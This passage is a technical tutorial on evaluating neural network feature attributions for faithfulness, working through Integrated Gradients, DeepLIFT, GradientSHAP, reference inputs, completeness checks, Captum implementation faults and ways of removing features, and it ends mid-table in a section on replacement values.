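# Scoring neural network attribution methods for faithfulness: comprehensiveness, monotonicity and sensitivity

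## What an attribution claims and what makes it faithful

A feature attribution method explains one output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, which should measure how much that part contributed to the output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone who relies on an attribution therefore needs a way to test it, and comprehensiveness, monotonicity and sensitivity are three groups of tests.

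A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired answers on many examples and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network applies the same arithmetic to every input. An input feature is one piece of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, a word in a sentence, or an applicant's income in a table. The output score is the single number to be explained, such as the probability of "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. A network that sorts images into a thousand classes has a thousand output scores, each with its own attribution.

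The gradient gives the slope of the output score with respect to each feature. A slope of 0.3 means that a tiny increase in the feature raises the score by 0.3 times that increase. Gradients take little compute, because training depends on them too, and many attribution methods start from them. But a gradient describes the network only very close to one input, so a feature can matter a great deal even where its slope is zero.

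*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for an input x = (x1, ..., xn) as a list (a1, ..., an), where ai is the contribution of feature xi to the output, relative to a second input used for comparison. For images, people usually draw the list as a heat map over the picture, also called a saliency map.

### Who uses attributions

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, used by 70.6% of respondents, and they named 16 techniques within it. Across all explanation methods, the most common goals were understanding patterns in data and building trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging (52.9%). Only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations.

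Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists in language software. Eight used SHAP, a family of methods based on a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. Seven used LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and six used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. One interviewee had found that attributions helped show why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims, and others worked on detecting hate speech or matching résumés to jobs. Eleven of the 15 said their methods did not meet their goals.

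The stakes are higher in regulated fields, where an explanation that sounds right but is wrong does direct harm. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, describes attributions as the "explainability layer" of automated decision systems, where people may use them to contest a refusal or audit a system for fairness. Yet 44.1% of respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The samples are small, and the survey may have attracted people who already liked explanations, so the true share of unchecked attributions could well be larger.

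### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that many earlier papers had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. Suppose the explanation points to earlier convictions, but the model relied mostly on the defendant's postcode. The explanation is plausible, so the judge accepts it and nobody looks into the postcode. An obviously absurd explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

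The reverse also happens. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the approach of several published systems. One of their datasets took its 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality markers, small labels that identify the left or right side of the body and that no radiologist would accept as a sign of disease.

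The researchers then tested the heat maps by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. Inserting the type of marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. So the networks did use the markers, and an attribution that pointed to them was faithful on that point, even if it looked implausible to a doctor. The swap doesn't confirm every number on the map, however. The finding also helps to explain why the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

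A heat map alone is weaker evidence than such an experiment. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* concludes from one set of maps that a model relied on both signs of the disease and undesirable shortcuts. A second, finer-grained set also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations, but for that set the paper says only that the model may have relied on shortcuts.

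An explanation can be useful without being faithful. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the maps contain no information about how the model works. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

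### An example network

A function with four features is small enough to check every score by hand:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.4·min(x1 + x2, 1) + 0.3·x3 + 0.1·x4

The input to explain is x = (1, 1, 1, 1), where the output is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. The term min(x1 + x2, 1) stops growing once x1 + x2 reaches 1. An ordinary neural network can compute it because min(s, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s), and max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, a standard activation function.

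Setting features to 0 has the following effects.

| Features set to 0 | Output | Fall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| x3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| x4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| all four | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The features x1 and x2 are redundant. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the term at its maximum. Removing both lowers the output by 0.4, which is as much as removing x3 and x4 together and more than removing any other pair. Two words of praise in a film review can behave like this if either is enough to make the review count as positive. The pair comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, where Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced the DeepLIFT method. They used it to show that removing one feature at a time can miss important features, and that gradients miss them too. At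 (1, 1, 1, 1) the slopes are 0 for x1 and x2, 0.3 for x3 and 0.1 for x4, so someone who read the gradient as an attribution would conclude that x1 and x2 play no part in the output.

### Reference input, replacement value and completeness

A contribution is always measured against a reference input, an "uninformative" input that represents the absence of a cause. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. A black image is a common choice of reference for object recognition. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the expected background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the original sequence. They suggest choosing a reference by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" In the example network, the reference input is (0, 0, 0,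 0), with an output of 0.1.

Changing the reference input can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line from the reference input to the input, gives each feature 1/2 when the reference is (0, 0). When the reference is (1, 0), it gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because only x2 differs between the reference and the input. Both attributions are correct because each compares the input with a different reference.

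Completeness means that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta. For the example network, the total must be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The gradient, read as an attribution, adds up to only 0.4, and the missing 0.4 equals the joint effect of x1 and x2. Completeness matters most when people use the model's score as a quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums, where a customer might want an account of the whole premium.

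The replacement value is a separate choice, made as part of the test. A network needs a number in every input position, so a test can't simply delete a feature and has to put a replacement value in its place. In the example, replacing x3 with 0 lowers the output by 0.3, while replacing it with 0.5 lowers it by only 0.15. The attribution under test is the same in both cases, because its reference input is still 0. Many papers call both the reference input and the replacement value the "baseline", and *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same symbol for both, so readers have to work out which one is meant.

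### Why there is no correct answer to compare with

Attributions for most networks can't be scored by comparing them with a correct attribution, because none exists. Deng and colleagues count this among the three main causes of doubt about attribution methods.

People cannot judge whether an attribution is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human annotations, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph, show where a person would look, but the network may use other parts of the image. In one image, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the leaf beneath a butterfly contributed to the classification.

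Even complete knowledge of the network doesn't determine a single correct attribution. The example network is fully described by its formula, in which x3 and x4 enter by simple addition, so their natural attributions are 0.3 and 0.1. But the formula doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 0.4 between x1 and x2. The attribution (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) divides it equally, while (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.1) gives all of it to x1. Both satisfy completeness, but so does the useless list (0.8, 0, 0, 0), because completeness fixes only the total. Equal shares seem fairer, but equal sharing is a further requirement that someone has to state and defend. The difficulty comes from the format, because a list with one number per feature can't show that x1 matters only if x2 is absent.

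Researchers can partly check attributions by building cases in which they know what the model uses, for example by planting a telltale word in the training texts and confirming that the model relies on it. That word should then rank near the top, but the correct score for every feature remains unknown, and the check applies only to models built for the purpose.

Most scores therefore rest on experiments on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat maps as claims about which parts of the input are more relevant than others, and such claims can be tested. If a feature contributed a lot, removing it should usually change the output a lot, but in cases like x1 and x2 this expectation fails for a feature that matters.

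Such experiments can mislead because an image with blanked-out pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that a method must be proved to satisfy. Axioms avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but they do not show how well a method works on a particular network.

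Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Explanations lose information by simplifying the model, so a determined critic can find inputs on which almost any method fails. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input, and a numerical score can begin to answer that.

### Three names, many formulas

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls after removing the features with the highest attributions. Monotonicity measures whether features with higher attributions have larger effects on the output. Sensitivity refers either to how attributions relate to changes in the output when features change, or to how much the attributions themselves change when the input shifts slightly.

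Each of these names covers several formulas. Comprehensiveness can be the fall after removing one fixed number of features, or an average over several numbers. Some monotonicity scores add features one at a time and watch for a steady rise, while others compute a correlation. "Sensitivity" is the most treacherous of the three:

- The Sensitivity axiom is a pass-or-fail requirement: a feature that alone changes the output must get a non-zero attribution.
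- Sensitivity-n is a correlation between summed attributions and changes in the output, and higher is better.
- Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution under small changes to the input, and lower means more stable.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found this confusion throughout the literature. Different papers use the same term for different quantities, and what is called robustness in one may be called stability or even fidelity in another. "High sensitivity", for example, can be a strength or a weakness of a method, depending on the formula used. Many papers also leave their terms undefined. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were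 supposed to achieve. These percentages are approximate because they used a language model to classify the papers, and it agreed with their own reading in 88% of a small sample.

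## Computing attributions with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP

Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP all build on the gradient, but they account for how the output changes between a reference input and the actual input, so they can assign attribution to features whose gradient is zero at the actual input. Their attributions are often the same on simple networks but can differ on deeper ones, and they also depend on the user's settings.

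### Gradient times input

The simplest way to turn a gradient into an attribution is to multiply each slope by the value of its feature:

ai = xi · ∂f/∂xi(x)

Here ∂f/∂xi(x) is the slope of the output f with respect to feature xi at the input x. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, to explain why each slope is multiplied by its feature's value. The slope is larger for x2, so the next dollar should go there. But if someone has put $100,000 into x1 and only $1,000 into x2, the products are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from x1. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the products a global one. Tests that remove whole features suit global attributions.

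Gradient times input is exact for a linear function like this forecast. For the example network, where every feature equals 1, it is the same as the gradient, (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1), and its sum is less than completeness requires. The sum can also be too large. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a single unit computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but the slope is 1, so gradient times input attributes 10.1 to x. At x = 9.9 it attributes 0, so a small step across the threshold changes the attribution by about 10.

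### Integrated Gradients

IG replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the input x:

ai = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the small changes along the line gives the total change in the output.

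In the example network with reference (0, 0, 0, 0), every feature equals α along the line, so x1 + x2 = 2α. The term min(x1 + x2, 1) grows until α = 0.5 and then stays flat. The output's slope with respect to each of x1 and x2 is therefore 0.4 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, averaging 0.2. The slopes for x3 and x4 are constant at 0.3 and 0.1, so IG gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), which adds up to the required 0.8.

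For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so a program takes the slope at m evenly spaced points and averages:

ai ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) · Σk=1..m ∂f/∂xi(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

With m = 5, the points lie at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Two of the five come before the bend, so x1 and x2 each get 0.16 and the total is 0.72, which is 10% short. With 25 steps, they each get 0.192 and the total is 0.784, which is 2% short. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. The position of the points also matters, and ten points at the midpoints of their intervals would give x1 and x2 exactly 0.2 each here.

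Captum is a widely used open-source library of attribution methods. According to its *Layer Attribution* documentation, one of its path-integral methods takes 50 steps by default and uses the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces and weights the points along the path unevenly to get an accurate integral from few points.

Paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness, but they can give different attributions. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 before raising x2 would give (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.1), because x1 alone brings the term to its maximum. The opposite order would give all 0.4 to x2. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats symmetric features alike. With it, two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference.

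The 2017 paper also argued that only IG satisfies these axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. They prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. One set combines completeness, linearity, a monotonicity condition on symmetric features, and the "dummy" axiom, which gives zero attribution to any feature that doesn't affect the function's output. So there is a sound case for IG, but it depends on accepting one of these sets.

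### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids the many steps by comparing two runs of the network. It first runs the network on the reference input and records every unit's output, called its reference activation. It then runs the network on the actual input and computes how much each unit's activation differs from its reference activation, written Δ. Finally, it goes backwards through the network once to work out how much each difference contributed to the difference in the network's output.

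The backward pass uses multipliers. If C is the contribution of Δx to Δt, the multiplier is m = C/Δx. It resembles a slope, but over a finite step instead of an infinitely small one. Multipliers combine across layers in the same way as gradients:

m(xi → z) = Σj m(xi → yj) · m(yj → z)

The sum runs over the units yj between xi and z. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear unit with one input, Shrikumar and colleagues propose the Rescale rule, m = Δy/Δx, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. If Δx is close to zero, the program uses the derivative instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

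The redundant pair in the example network, x1 and x2, passes through one rectified linear unit (ReLU), labelled r below.

| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| r = max(0, h) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 − r | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The slope of the ReLU at h = −1 is 0, so the gradient with respect to x1 and x2 is also 0. DeepLIFT instead uses the ReLU's multiplier, which is the change in its output from the reference divided by the change in its input, or −1/−2 = 0.5. The multipliers along the path from x1 to the output are −1, 0.5, −1 and 0.4, and their product is 0.2. Since x1 differs from its reference by 1, its attribution is 0.2, and so is that of x2. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule therefore gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), the same as IG.

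Rescale can give misleading attributions when positive and negative contributions cancel inside a unit. Take min(x1, x2), which a network can compute as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2), at the input (3, 1) with reference (0, 0). The ReLU receives 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, and outputs 2. Its multiplier is 2/2 = 1, so x1 gets 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, while x2 gets 1. The attribution to x1 is 0 even though setting x1 to its reference value would reduce the output from 1 to 0. IG also gives (0, 1), because x2 is the smaller input at every point on the line after the reference.

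Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It splits Δx into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻, and measures the effect of each part both with and without the other. For a unit y = σ(x) with reference x⁰:

Δy⁺ = ½[σ(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − σ(x⁰)] + ½[σ(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − σ(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

The formula for Δy⁻ is the same, with the positive and negative parts swapped. In the example, the positive part 3 contributes ½·3 + ½·2 = 2.5, and the negative part −1 contributes ½·0 + ½·(−1) = −0.5. So x1 gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x2 gets 0.5, an equal split of the output. On the four-feature example network, RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale because x1 and x2 both push the ReLU in the same direction.

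Rescale sometimes works better than RevealCancel. When a small input to a unit is noise that doesn't reach the unit's threshold, RevealCancel may still assign it a contribution, while Rescale assigns none. On simulated DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues reduced noise by using Rescale in the early, pattern-detecting layers and RevealCancel only in the later, fully connected layer. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse. Captum supports only Rescale, so DeepLIFT results computed with Captum don't measure how well RevealCancel performs.

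### Shapley values and GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP takes its name from Shapley values, the game theory rule behind the SHAP methods. Suppose all features start at their reference values and switch to their actual values one at a time, in some order. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature switches, averaged over all possible orders.

In the example network, x1 switches before x2 in half of the orders and adds 0.4. In the other half, x2 has already brought the term to its maximum, so x1 adds nothing. The Shapley value of x1 is the average, 0.2, and the full list is again (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1). Four features have only 24 orders. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial orders, and that even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

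*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP values, which apply the Shapley rule to the model's expected output. Features not yet switched to their input values take a range of plausible values instead of one fixed reference value, and the payoff is the average output over that range. The paper showed that SHAP values are the only ones with a certain set of desirable properties within a class of additive explanations, which represent the output as a constant plus one contribution per feature.

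*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduced a related method called expected gradients, which removes the need to pick a single reference for IG. In that *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) paper, the attribution is an average over random references x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1:

ai = E[(xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi(x′ + α(x − x′))]

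This equals the average of the IG attributions over all the references. A program can estimate it from random draws, one batch at a time. The paper used this to include attributions in the training objective.

GradientSHAP estimates the same average, with optional noise. As Captum describes it, a program repeats the following steps for each sample:

1. Add random noise to the input.
2. Draw a reference at random from a given set.
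3. Pick a random point on the line between the noisy input and the reference.
4. Compute the gradient at that point and multiply it by the difference between input and reference.

The attribution is the average over all samples. Suppose the example network is used without noise and the references (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) are equally likely. The zero reference gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), as before. With (1, 0, 0, 0), x1 is 1 along the whole line, so the term stays at its maximum and the attribution is (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1). Over many samples, the GradientSHAP attribution approaches (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). The total is 0.6, as completeness requires, because the reference outputs, 0.1 and 0.5, have a mean of 0.3.

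GradientSHAP gives erratic results with few samples, and Captum's documented defaults are 5 samples and no noise. With only the zero reference, each sample gives x1 a value of 0.4 if it lands in the first half of the line and 0 if it lands in the second, with equal chance. In about 19% of runs, at most one of the five samples lands in the first half, so x1 averages 0.08 or less and ranks below x4, which gets 0.1. The true order puts x1 above x4, so any score based on the ranking would change in those runs.

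Captum's *Attribution Algorithms* page lists two assumptions under which GradientSHAP approximates SHAP values. The features must be independent, because the method draws reference values without regard to the features kept from the input. If height and weight are correlated, for example, some samples will combine heights and weights that rarely occur together. The explanation model must also be linear between the input and the references, so that a feature's effect doesn't depend on whether the other features have their input or reference values.

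Taking more samples doesn't remove the error caused by a failed assumption. For min(x1, x2) at (3, 1) with reference (0, 0) and no noise, GradientSHAP converges to the IG result, (0, 1), while the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). Despite its name, GradientSHAP therefore doesn't reliably approximate Shapley values on networks with strong interactions.

DeepLIFT can also use several references. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over many references, so that they sum to the difference between the output and the mean output for the references. For the two references above, DeepSHAP also gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) explains the connection to Shapley values by describing DeepLIFT values as Shapley-type values for a linearised version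 of the network.

### When the methods agree and when they part

Ancona and colleagues rewrote DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as a modified gradient. Their version follows the ordinary gradient calculation but replaces the slope of every nonlinear unit σ(z) with its average slope between the reference and the input, (σ(z) − σ(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's input at the reference. It then multiplies the result by xi − x′i. IG averages the slope of the whole network along the line from the reference to the input, whereas DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and multiplies the averages.

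Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule give the same attributions if the network has one layer of nonlinear units between linear layers, as the example network does. As the input moves along the straight line, each unit's z changes at a constant rate from z̄ to z, so the unit's average slope along the line equals the Rescale multiplier. In deeper networks, z can change at a varying rate or reverse direction, and the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages, so the two methods can give different attributions.

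Gradient times input gives the same attributions as them in some cases. With a zero reference, all three agree on a linear model and on a network that uses only ReLUs and has no added constants. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, and the slopes stay the same along the whole line. The example network doesn't meet this condition because of the constant in 1 − x1 − x2.

In tests on image and text classifiers, Ancona and colleagues found that IG and DeepLIFT behaved very similarly on most networks, and they concluded that DeepLIFT is usually a good and faster approximation. But similar behaviour on average doesn't rule out differences on a particular network. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that show one:

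F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

G(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

F and G give the same output for every input. If x1 is at least 1, both compute ReLU(x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2)); otherwise, both give 0. The output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1), and the attributions are as follows.

| Method | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| IG | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

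In F, the inner ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged. The outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The attributions are 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 and −1 · 0.5 = −0.5. In G, the input to the inner ReLU for x1 goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The attributions are 3 · 2/3 = 2 and −1. Along the line, the input to G's outer ReLU dips below 0 before rising to 1, but the dip doesn't affect the multiplier because DeepLIFT uses only the two end points.

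Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. IG has it because it depends only on the function's slopes. They argue that DeepLIFT's violation matters in practice, since training may arrive at either of two sets of weights for reasons unrelated to the function. Any test that only changes the inputs and reads the outputs gives identical results for F and G, so it can't show that (1.5, −0.5) is right for one and (2, −1) for the other. This limit applies even if, as one could argue, a faithful explanation should reflect how a network computes its output, which F and G do differently.

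Multiplication causes a more serious failure. Ancona and colleagues illustrate it with ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (3, 1) with a zero reference, the output is 2, but if DeepLIFT uses ordinary slopes for the product, it attributes 2 to each input, for a total of 4. IG gives (4/3, 2/3), which correctly sums to 2. LSTMs, networks that read text word by word, multiply signals by "gates", so Ancona and colleagues advise against using this form of DeepLIFT for them.

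As of June 2026, Captum's source code has a special rule for products, which splits the joint effect evenly and gives (1, 1) in this example. This restores completeness, but the result still differs from IG. According to a note in the code, Captum can't reach the nonlinear parts inside PyTorch's built-in LSTMs, so users would have to build their own versions.

### Choices that change the numbers

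*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021) warns that the quality of IG, DeepLIFT and the SHAP variants depends on the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. The absence of signal matters because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the reference, the attribution would include traces of it. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word, with a vector of zeros.

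A feature that equals its reference value always gets zero attribution from IG and Rescale, because both multiply by xi − x′i. With a black reference image, black pixels therefore get zero attribution even if the network relies on a black object. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a set of small tests for attribution methods, gives the example of a heart rate of 0, which is highly informative but gets zero attribution when the reference is also 0. Using several references reduces the problem but takes more computation.

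Users also have to decide which output to explain. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities with softmax, or with sigmoid if there is only one logit. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain logits. They consider a sigmoid output with logit x1 + x2 and a reference input of zero, where the probability is 0.5. When x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, the probability is almost 1, and x1 gets an attribution of 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so they get 0.25 each. The attribution of x1 has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

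By contrast, IG's developers recommend explaining the softmax output and not the logits, as quoted in *Comment on IG tutorial on text*, a question about Captum reposted on Lightrun. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but attributions for the logit and the probability may rank features differently. For a fair test, the attribution and the score should refer to the same output.

The sign of an attribution also affects a feature's rank. A feature with an attribution of −0.5 lowered the output. It ranks below a feature with 0.3 when sorted by value, but above it when sorted by absolute value, so a metric that removes the "most important" features first will remove different ones depending on the sorting. A similar choice arises when combining the attributions for a pixel's three colour channels or a word's hundreds of embedding components. Ancona and colleagues add up the signed attributions,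 so a pixel with 0.3, −0.3 and 0 gets a total of 0. Adding up absolute values would give it 0.6.

Published comparisons often don't state these settings. An example in Interpreto's *Gradient SHAP* documentation uses 20 samples, noise of 0.1 and a single reference of zero, quite unlike Captum's defaults. "GradientSHAP" results in two papers can therefore come from rather different calculations.

### The completeness check

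Every method here except gradient times input comes with a built-in check on the arithmetic:

δ = Σi ai − (f(x) − f(x′))

A δ close to zero means that the attributions add up correctly. With several references, the mean reference output replaces f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check for IG and advise using more steps if it fails. For GradientSHAP, a large δ usually means that more samples are needed, although noise can also shift the total. DeepLIFT has no steps to increase, so a large δ suggests that the software doesn't handle some operation properly.

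The check finds errors in the calculation, not unfaithful attributions. Both (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) pass it for the network G.

### A fault in Captum's DeepLIFT

Lee and colleagues found a fault in Captum by testing its methods on networks whose behaviour they knew in advance. One test network has features that raise the logits of all classes equally. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so these features have no effect on the probabilities and should receive zero attribution. The mask error measures how much attribution they receive, so lower is better.

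| What DeepLIFT explained | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, Captum's default code | 62.9 |
| Logits | 0.991 |
| Logits, with normalisation | 0 |

The cause was a misplaced normalisation step. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest normalising when someone explains a logit, by subtracting from each feature's contribution its mean contribution to all the classes. A feature that raises every logit equally then gets zero. Captum instead normalised only when the user explained probabilities. The error had a standard deviation of 80.5 across five randomly initialised networks, but it was only 0.002 on trained networks in the same test, so ordinary use might not have revealed the fault.

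Lightrun's *pytorch captum large deeplift delta with bert explicit softmax init* reproduces a 2020 discussion in which one user reported a DeepLIFT completeness error (δ) of 1,294,020 for a language model. The error fell to about −8.5 after a change to the normalisation. Another example in the thread satisfied completeness only when softmax used the plain Rescale rule.

The June 2026 source code of Captum no longer contains the misplaced step, but it doesn't normalise logits, so explaining probabilities through a softmax layer can still give credit to irrelevant features. Suppose two classes have the logits x1 + x2 and x2. The probability of the first class depends only on x1, and it rises from 0.5 to 0.731 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Captum's rule divides this rise by the change in the first logit, which is 2, and so gives 0.116 to each feature. The total is correct, but half of it goes to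 x2, which doesn't affect the probability. IG on the probability gives (0.231, 0), and DeepLIFT on the logits, normalised by hand, gives (0.5, 0).

The softmax function in an installed copy is worth checking, since older releases remain in use. piwheels' *captum* page dates version 0.8.0 to March 2025 and version 0.9.0 to April 2026. Older results may also be affected by a separate fault in max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. A report on GitHub traces the fault to version 0.6.0, where a change in data format made the code use only the first part of an array. The June 2026 code uses the whole array.

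## Choosing how to remove a feature

Comprehensiveness, most monotonicity scores and Sensitivity-n measure how removing features from the input changes the network's output. The tester has to either replace each removed feature with something else or change the network, and this choice can determine which attribution method scores best.

### The options

The simplest option is a fixed replacement value. For images, common choices are black, the mean colour of the training images, or a blurred copy of the region. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a recent comparison of image attributions, uses the mean colour. Fixed values take little compute and are repeatable, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, saw no clear justification for treating any of them as the absence of information. Zero is black in raw pixels, but many programs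 first subtract the mean colour, which makes zero the mean. A mean may be a value that never occurs, such as 0.5 for a yes-or-no column in a table. Blurring keeps the picture closer to a natural one but removes less information, because rough shapes and colours remain.

A program can delete a word from a text, which shortens the sequence and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. It can also replace the word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands in for hidden words during the first stage of training models such as BERT, or replace the word's embedding with zeros. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, it can also use an attention mask to keep the removed word's information from reaching the other words.

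Sampling avoids relying on a single value. The program replaces the removed features many times with values from the data and averages the outputs. It can draw these values independently of the features it keeps, or conditionally on them. Let S be the set of kept features, xS their values, and X a random input from the data. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, slightly simplified, the two averages are:

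Independent: v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]

Researchers call the first kind of removal interventional and the second conditional or observational. The two are guaranteed to give the same result only if the features are independent of each other.

The example network shows how much the options can differ. Suppose x3 and x4 are always equal in the data, both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the other half. Removing x3 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) then has these effects.

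| Replacement for x3 | Average output | Fall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The mean, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Independent draws from the data | 0.75 | 0.15 |
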